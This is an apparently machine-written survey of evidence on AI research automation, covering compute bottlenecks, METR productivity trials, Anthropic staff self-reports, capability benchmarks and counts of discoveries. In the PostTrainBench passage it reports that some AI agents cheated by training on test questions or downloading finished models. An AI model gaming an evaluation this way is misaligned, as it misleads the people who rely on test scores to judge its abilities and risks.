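*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tries to firm up the intuition with a thought experiment about three companies, each with 10 million chip-years of computing in total. The first has 500 million chips for about a week, the second has 10 million chips for a year, and the third has 200,000 chips for 50 years. The third also has 50 times as many staff as the second, all of them world-class. Going from a week to a year would presumably make research at least ten times as productive, so going from a year to 50 years should help at least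 as much. The article's best guess is that this second step would make research about 20 times as productive.

The formula shows why the second step doesn't follow from the first. Suppose ρ = −1 and treat a fiftieth of the time as a fiftieth of the labour. Output then falls about 25-fold, but 50 times the labour less than doubles it. Human speed needn't be special to produce this asymmetry, because companies choose how many chips to buy based on how fast their staff work.

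Davidson's warning against borrowing ρ from other industries is more convincing. Those estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that use the plentiful input. AI researchers might do this in weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

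Even if experiments come to need very little computing power, other limits may reduce the gains from adding labour. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that progress may depend on how well millions of AI researchers can divide up their work and combine the results.

### What small experiments can miss

Researchers can learn from small experiments only if the results carry over to large models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many software ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas help only at large scale. Training a model to reason before it answers would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2, OpenAI's small model of 2019, but became very important for much larger models.

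*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the benefit of a better model design can depend on scale. It compared small versions of the LSTM, a design common in language models before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and one twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level. Extending the two trends to the amounts of compute used in 2023 gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

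A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale, contributed another factor of 3.7. With the small gains that don't depend on scale, the total comes to about 3,360-fold, revised down from the figure Tadepalli used. A company needs a lot of compute to get the full benefit of changes like the Transformer, and may also need it to recognise how large the benefit is.

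The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the extrapolation isn't valid, the 352-fold figure is unreliable. If it is valid, small experiments were enough to reveal one of the most important scale-dependent advances in the field, which supports Davidson's side. However, Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won, and AI researchers would have to look for the next one without that knowledge.

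Anson Ho makes the most developed case for compute limits in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026. He estimates that efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out nearly six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs don't look that different to him. He concludes that much of the gain must have come from better data and from a few changes that help more as training compute grows.

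This limit is separate from the shortage of experiment compute, but it is the same one that casts doubt on the estimates of r. To get around it, AI researchers would have to find either designs that scale much better than today's or a great many improvements that work at any scale. Ho thinks both are probably hard, asking "otherwise, why haven't we found these innovations already?" Cunningham and colleagues' reply, that companies with a growing stock of chips had little reason to look, would apply here too.

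Ho acknowledges weak points in his case. He doesn't want to rely too heavily on one set of experiments, and he notes that AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain this more easily than scale-dependent methods would. If AI systems can keep producing better training data and practice tasks, they may sustain fast progress on the same chips.

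On balance, Ho guesses that compute bottlenecks "will be strong". He gives about a 15% chance that software will improve by five orders of magnitude within a year once AI research is automated. Davidson gives 10–40% for nearly the same event with a fixed stock of chips. They argue opposite sides but give similar odds because Davidson also thinks compute could become a serious limit after the first few orders of magnitude. Ho expects automation to speed up AI progress and doubts only that the speedup would be so extreme.

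## Trials with developers and what staff say about their own gains

Any forecast of how much extra research labour will speed up AI progress needs an estimate of how much labour AI adds now. Researchers can time people working with and without AI, or ask them how much it helps. The two methods produced opposite results for experienced programmers in early 2025.

### A trial that found a slowdown

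*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. All of them contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had an average of five years' experience with their project. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for additions.

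Each developer listed real fixes and features to work on, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use generative AI on each task. When it was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

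The trial improved on earlier field studies mainly by fixing the tasks before the coin flip. These studies counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and found gains of 14–51%. But a developer with AI may write longer code that does the same job, or split one change into several. Other experiments timed people directly but gave them artificial tasks, such as building a very basic web server.

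In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts, given a description of the trial, predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

The slowdown is now weak evidence about AI research. The tools are long out of date, more than half of the developers had never used Cursor before, and people who know a huge codebase well probably have less to gain from an assistant that doesn't know it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, found evidence for five, and noted that many of the contributing factors were specific to this setting. The developers also misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which matters more today than the slowdown because companies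 still rely on what staff say about their own gains.

### Why METR could not repeat it

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut completion time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with a margin of error from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with a margin of error from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. These estimates equate to working about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast as without AI, but neither is clearly different from no effect.

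METR thinks the true gains were larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that would have shown them. Some developers refused to join if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and does nothing for the other five, it saves a quarter of the developer's time. But if the developer submits only the second five, the trial will find no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction.

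AI agents also made the timing unreliable, because they can work unattended. A developer who runs three agents at once may finish three tasks in two hours. If each task would have taken two hours by hand, the time per task shows no gain, although the developer has done three times as much.

It is hard to tell how much the missing tasks matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, which supports METR's concern, but the extra gain on those tasks was small. Even if participants had withheld half of their work, AI would have had to make that half more than 15 times faster to double their overall speed. The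 developers who never joined could have gained more, since they include the heaviest users of AI.

METR thinks developers are likely faster with AI now than they were in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". The redesigns METR is considering include shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and assigning each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Assigning people this way would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would give those who dislike working without AI even more reason not to take part.

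### Estimates without a control group

METR has also estimated time savings without requiring anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time people spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The researcher considers these a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. The method counts a task that nobody would have bothered to do by hand as a large saving, and it leaves out tasks done without Claude Code.

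Epoch AI applied the same idea to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change. On a small but growing share of the days that contributors worked, each produced what would have taken an unaided engineer more than 24 hours. If the estimates are right, that is more than such an engineer could do in a day, though the figure doesn't measure how valuable the code was.

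A third approach follows the same people as they take up new tools. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that an employee's output rose as they adopted AI. Hiring more productive people can't explain that rise, but employees may have adopted the tools when they had a lot of suitable work to do. The company also closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Those figures are harder to inflate than lines of code, but they don't measure research. In August 2026, people were also struggling to keep up with their agents. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

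### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's employees have reported rapidly growing gains from AI. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who put their productivity gain at 50%, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was that Mythos Preview, then a new model, quadrupled their output, The Decoder reported. By autumn, staff were saying informally that the company's internal models gave them an uplift of about 12x, according to Cotra.

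These figures were collected in different ways, so they don't form a proper series. The March survey was a poll on the workplace chat program Slack, and the autumn figure comes from informal reports. One earlier Anthropic system card, a document describing a new model's abilities and risks, covered only heavy users. Their median estimate was twofold and their mean above threefold, so a few people must have given very high answers. Wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suspected that the figures were inflated. The rise from 1.5 to 12 therefore reflects changes in who answered and what they had in mind, as well as better AI.

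Anthropic thought the fourfold figure was somewhat too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that reasonably informed employees who had thought about the question in detail would put the speedup of their labour closer to 1.5 than to 4.

One can check the reports against the pace of the company's research. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

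pace of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, four times the labour multiplies the pace by 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Yet Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling. If the formula is roughly right, the median employee either overestimated the gain or was describing something other than labour uplift.

By the same formula, an uplift of 12 makes the pace 3.9 times as fast, about double the speedup that METR measured at Anthropic in October 2026. Cotra still thinks the staff's figure fits that measurement surprisingly well. In her model, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need a growing uplift just to hold the new pace, and by autumn they might have needed an uplift of about 10. The self-reports therefore support her account only if ideas have been getting harder to find as quickly as she assumes. *AI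 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a lower estimate from the company itself, in a system card from about six weeks before METR's report, which put the overall speedup at 1.5 or more. By Greenblatt's formula, a speedup of 1.5 would require an uplift of only 2.1.

### Speed and value

Much of the trouble with these surveys is that people can interpret the question differently. Those who think about the time saved will report a larger gain than those who think about the value of their work, especially if AI leads them to take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In the August 2025 survey, tasks that would otherwise have been skipped made up 27% of the work that Anthropic's staff did with Claude.

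To see how much this matters, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median answer was threefold when the question concerned speed. For the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on which of three questions people were answering:

- How many months would it have taken you, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
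- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

METR meant the first and last questions to be equivalent. Someone who would have needed two months to do their work without AI should also say that they would have produced half the value in one month. The answers differed noticeably, so even people who understand the distinction between speed and value may not be able to quantify it reliably.

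METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected for it. The sample is also a problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

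METR suggests that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity as well as employees. A manager who decides whether AI tools are worth their cost has some reason to think about the results. But managers still have to imagine a team working without AI, and they may know less than employees about how the work gets done.

### A survey used to rule out danger

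Anthropic has also relied on its staff's opinions in judging whether a model is dangerous. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. By then, Anthropic's models were scoring near the maximum on most of its tests of autonomous work, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the key question, Anthropic reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to the software around it.

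METR examined this evidence in March and April 2026. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the lowest answer staff could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same result as sixteen who thought it impossible. Staff also read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher danger level in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought both might lead people to rate the model as less capable.

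Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could only lower the count of worried employees. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected to Anthropic counting the missing answer as a no.

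Better answers would still have left a gap in the argument, because METR thought that ruling out full automation was not enough to rule out the danger. If AI did all the coding, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, it would not have replaced the researchers, but progress could still become much faster.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It asked Anthropic to survey more people, describe what access they had had to the model, word the questions neutrally, and either offer an answer such as "<1%" or let people give any percentage. It also suggested tracking measures that don't depend on opinion, such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

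Opinion was less uniform about the next model, Mythos Preview. Todd describes an Anthropic survey in which one of 18 researchers thought it could already replace an entry-level colleague. That one answer is more than 5% of the total, and it is impossible to tell whether the researcher judged the model better than the others did or overrated it.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

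Kwa's note "Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x" starts from the eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, rather than from people's opinions. Anthropic warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa asks what the increase would imply if the new code were as good as the old.

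Let M be the increase in code, here 8, and β the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa takes β to be one half, roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI doesn't help with anything else. In the simplest model, where researchers keep dividing their time as before, labour uplift is

U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Researchers might not keep the same division, though. If code is of little use without more of the other work, they should spend less time coding. If code can stand in for the other work, they should spend more. The general formulas are

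U = (β g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where g is how many times more code a person produces per hour of coding, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. Given M = 8, each value of σ determines the rest:

| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup per hour, g | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
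| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes, because the two unknowns offset each other. When σ is low, researchers spend little time coding, so they could have produced eight times the code only if AI made that coding extremely fast. When σ is high, a much smaller speedup is enough. Near σ = 1, changing σ changes ln U in proportion to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that.

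The result makes it unnecessary to know σ, which is useful because nobody does. But the uplift still depends heavily on β and on how much of the extra code is real. Since 8 is 2 cubed, the simple model gives an uplift above 2 only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR and one of the leaders of the 2025 trial, thinks Kwa updated too much on a single metric. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.7 times as much useful code. Applying the simple formula to different assumptions gives these uplifts:

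| Increase in useful code | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (all of it counts) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 (AI code is 1.83 times as long) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.7 (Rush's discounts) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The factor of 1.83 comes from METR's 2025 trial, in which ten developers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI. The margin of error runs from 1.22 to 2.57, and the trial used much older models. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase at Anthropic. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and it then rose to 5.8 and 8 times without the newer models seeming much wordier. This is a reasonable argument against a large correction for length, but it doesn't address Rush's other point, because people may well write more code of little value as code becomes easier to produce.

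Kwa also tries a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and gets an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7. Also discounting for length lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1.

All these calculations assume that researchers spend their time where it helps research most. Kwa calls this assumption somewhat dubious, since coding with AI can be more fun. The 2025 trial also gives reason to doubt it, because developers chose to use AI tools even though the tools slowed them down.

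The figure may also be higher, because Kwa's simple estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2 if AI makes the rest of a researcher's work even 1.3 times faster. An uplift above 2 in spring 2026 is therefore plausible, but it depends on guesses about working time and code quality, and the coincidence with e² does not resolve them.

### Correcting the self-reports

Combining the trial with the surveys gives a crude correction for self-reported gains. The developers in 2025 believed AI made them about 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was 0.84 times their speed without it, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were equally mistaken in March 2026, the fourfold gain they reported was really about 2.7-fold. If they were also reporting speed, and value rose less than speed to the same extent as in METR's survey, the gain in value was between 1.3-fold and 1.8-fold,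 which is close to Redwood Research's 1.5. The same two corrections would reduce the twelvefold gain reported in autumn 2026 to between fourfold and fivefold.

Neither correction is well founded. The first comes from 16 people using tools that were new to many of them, and experienced users may judge better. The second comes from different workers at different organisations, and it may count part of the same error twice. Still, even modest errors of the kinds METR has documented would bring a reported gain of 4 below 2.

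A new trial to check this could probably time only short, separate tasks, and its tools would be out of date by the time the results came out. It would also miss much of what changes when people have AI for months, including which projects they attempt. Surveys can cover all of that, but respondents have to imagine the same months without AI, which is getting harder. One Anthropic employee quoted by The Decoder had not personally written any code for about five months.

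## Benchmarks and public records of progress

People outside the AI companies can't time the companies' researchers, but they can test the released models to see whether scores are rising faster than before. They can also count discoveries in fields where people use AI heavily. This evidence gives an independent view of which parts of research AI can do and whether the pace has changed, but it doesn't measure labour uplift.

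### Tests of research ability

*RE-Bench*, an early comparison of AI agents with human experts, used seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering and 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when given two hours per problem, but the experts gained more from extra time and narrowly outscored the agents at eight hours.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a more complete piece of AI development: post-training, which turns a raw language model that can only continue a text into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small raw model, a test to improve it on, one Nvidia H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. It had to find training data, write the training code and decide what to try. The benchmark used four raw models and seven tests, which covered competition mathematics, school mathematics,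 science, coding, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing correct commands for other software).

The human baseline is the official assistant version of each model, which its developer's staff produced. The comparison is uneven in both directions, because official post-training can use thousands of hours of chip time but has to make a model good at many things, while an agent could aim at a single test.

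The overall score is a weighted average in which each test's weight is proportional to

1 ÷ (official version's score − raw model's score)

Tests on which official post-training helped least therefore count most. One point on competition mathematics is worth about three points on function calling.

| What Rank and colleagues tested | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Raw models | 7.5% |
| Models trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
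| Models trained by Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Raw models shown a few worked examples | 18.1% |
| Models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 23.2% |
| Official assistant versions | 51.1% |

The best agent closed a little over a third of the gap between the raw models and the official versions. Even that overstates what it achieved, because giving the raw models worked examples, without any training, raised their score to 18.1%. Opus 4.6 beat that score only because of function calling, where it raised the average from 1.5% to 76%. On the other six tests combined, its models did slightly worse than the raw models with worked examples.

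Agents sometimes beat the professionals on a narrow target. One trained Google's Gemma 3 to score 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. But agents made poor decisions about experiments. In one run, Opus 4.5 spent nearly six of its ten hours on a training job that a quick estimate would have shown was much too large to finish. It then cut the data to a tenth and eventually raised the model's coding score from zero to 37%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model, so Rank and colleagues had a language model inspect the runs and gave any agent that cheated the raw model's score.

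These results date from March 2026. The top score had more than doubled in about four months, and much stronger models have come out since, so agents in late 2026 presumably do considerably better. Scores on some other tests are already near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

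The companies' own tests of research ability have the same problem. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's (2026) system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model beat the best human performance on every task in the company's automated research suite. On a task that involves making low-level chip code run faster, its best result was a 399-fold speedup, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6 and 252-fold for the older Opus 4.5. Once every new model passes a test, the test can't rule out dangerous abilities, and score differences above the pass mark may not track general ability.

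Yet Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers, especially senior ones. Passing the tests is easier than doing the job. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) points out that most tests of automated research measure progress within a single problem. Researchers, however, carry lessons from one project to the next. Automatic scoring can also be too generous. METR's *Notes* describe a check in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

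Harder tests are expensive to make, so there are few of them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. A model with an even chance of completing each task would do at least as well half the time.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon puts tasks of very different lengths on one scale, so it can follow models over many years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

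p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and h and k are the values that fit the model's results best. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the time horizon. A larger k means that success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, equal to h ÷ 4^(1/k).

METR (2026) stresses that a time horizon is not how long a model can work alone, because models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they complete. The human completion times also come from people new to the project, who need longer than an experienced employee would. The tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear goals that a program can check.

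METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks. The yearly growth factors below follow from its doubling times.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Yearly growth | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 10× | 89 days | 17× |

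METR's original and revised task sets both show faster growth in recent years, but by different amounts. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the estimated yearly growth since 2024 from tenfold to 17-fold. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Projections a few years ahead will differ widely depending on which task set is used.

METR has barely enough long tasks to measure the latest models. It estimates that an early version of Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a wide margin of error, and warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable. The time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and estimating it takes plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. The set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours, according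 to METR's analysis of the errors (METR 2026). Todd guesses that the true horizon for Mythos Preview is around 40 hours, longer than any task in the set.

Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon of 12 hours is very uncertain, with a margin of error from 5 to 61 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists these figures, also shows that the 80% horizon rose only from 66 minutes for GPT-5.2 to 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, while the 50% horizon doubled. Part of the doubling may come from the shape of the fitted curve. If a strong model fails a few very easy tasks, the curve flattens, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR found that reasonable alternative curves would cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and could double the 80% horizons.

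As of 6 October, METR had logged no update to its public time-horizon series since adding Mythos Preview on 8 May, so the series can't show whether progress changed pace over the summer of 2026.

A separate set of tests gives the trend some support. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, and has timed experts on over a third of them. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above that faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of an even faster trend.

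### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a broader range of abilities than the time horizon. It combines several dozen benchmarks by estimating how difficult each one is and how capable each model is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that works on the same principle:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

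Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This lets researchers compare two models that have never taken the same test, if results from other models link the tests they did take.

The scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then scales the other scores to match. A steady rise on the index doesn't show that AI's usefulness for research is rising steadily, because the last few points might add much more usefulness than the first few.

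The index rose by 6 points a year up to GPT-4.5. It has risen by 14 a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that progress since then fits a straight line. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, half a point above the line. No public model listed through mid-August beat that score, and by then the line had reached 164.5. The 2-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress and is within the normal scatter.

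The data on public models alone show one change of pace, in late 2024, and no second one by August 2026. AI labour can't explain the 2024 change, because AI was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code then. The new way of training models is a much better explanation. *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that the faster pace would probably fade in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. The index had shown no clear slowdown by summer 2026.

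In April, Epoch AI tested whether progress sped up at a single break or accelerated continuously. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later models' results. Two separate straight lines did best for the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, with progress two to three times faster after the break. But several continuously accelerating curves predicted almost as well. A fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers have not trained for much. The other three measures consist largely of coding and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and developers have concentrated their training.

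Mythos Preview is the main candidate for a more recent break in the trend. On Anthropic's version of the index, it appeared to represent six months of progress in two months, though outside estimates put it close to Epoch AI's trend. Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance and an unusually large training run, since the model's price suggests it is about five times the size of its predecessor. Neither would be easy to repeat every two months. Todd also considers whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast, but the uplift estimates from that spring are too low to support this.

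Public scores also lag behind the models companies have internally. According to Globaia, METR's October figure for the pace at Anthropic is higher than the company's own mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. An acceleration inside a company could therefore continue for some months before it appeared in the index.

### Counting discoveries

If AI is speeding up research, discoveries should be arriving faster. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* collected public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithm design, and looked for a change around January 2026. Looking only at the total avoids having to decide how much credit AI deserves for each discovery.

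The change was largest in cybersecurity. The table shows how many security flaws four projects or companies disclosed. The yearly rates assume that each keeps disclosing flaws at the same pace for the rest of 2026.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | about 8× | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | about 11× | at least 46% |
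| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | about 2.8× | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | about 2.5× | 1.3% |

Many of the new flaws are minor, but not all are. cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, had two flaws above the lowest severity in 2025 and 14 in the first half of 2026. In one database, the number of disclosed flaws grew by 45% in half a year, while the number that attackers are known to have used grew by 10%. Attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so this gap may not last.

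Some of the rise reflects heavy spending on the search. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws. Fear of AI-assisted attacks may also have led companies to search more with older methods, which could explain why so few of Microsoft's flaws carry an AI label.

In mathematics, METR found a likely acceleration that is hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers nearly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, but counting papers doesn't measure discoveries. Lists of famous open problems are a better guide to importance. AI helped solve all or part of three problems on these lists in 2026, but the lists are too short to give a reliable rate. Problems on the mathematician Paul Erdős's much longer list do seem to be getting solved faster. However, METR had to guess many of the dates, and the rate had already risen in 2024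 for reasons it couldn't explain.

The results for algorithms matter most for AI research, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven series it covers. Two of them are contests to train a small AI model as quickly as possible. In the nanoGPT contest, which uses a language model, training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019. Five contributions came from AI and account for a fairly small share of the total. In the CIFAR-10 contest, which uses a model that recognises images, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by 23%, which is not an unusually large step. The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, none of them credited to AI. The other series cover data compression, matrix multiplication and two measures of progress in solving optimisation problems.

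METR calls this a puzzle, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved on the best known result for all five optimisation problems they tried. One possible reason is secrecy, since AI companies have a strong incentive to keep better training methods to themselves. Anthropic also limits how much Claude Fable 5 will help outsiders with frontier model development. Another possible reason is that AI is helping more while the remaining improvements are getting harder to find, which would keep the pace steady. Experts have worked on Stockfish and matrix multiplication for decades, so progress on them may be a poor guide to progress in a young field like language-model training.

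Some of the data series also had only a handful of entries, and one gets a new figure only once a year. AI agents collected the data, so METR warns that errors probably remain. The study is fairly good evidence against a dramatic acceleration in public algorithmic progress by August 2026, but weak evidence about what was happening inside the companies.

### Mathematics and the cost of checking

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 go well beyond those in METR's study. In August, METR counted six of the seven Millennium Prize problems as open. In November, AI helped prove one of the six, the Riemann hypothesis.

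Two of the results that METR counted give some idea of what AI contributes. In the first, Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more variables. According to the conjecture, if formulas that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication pass a certain test from calculus, other formulas of the same kind can always undo them. A computer can check a counterexample like this quickly by running the calculus test and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. METR credits OpenAI's Astra with the second result, the construction of a non-sofic group, which is an algebraic structure that finite ones can't approximate in a particular sense. This answered half of a problem on a list kept by the mathematician Ben Green.

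Results like these are good evidence that AI can do more than carry out other people's ideas. But they don't show that it can do research without people. METR points out that even when the instruction is generic, people may have used expertise to choose the problem, train the model and verify the answer.

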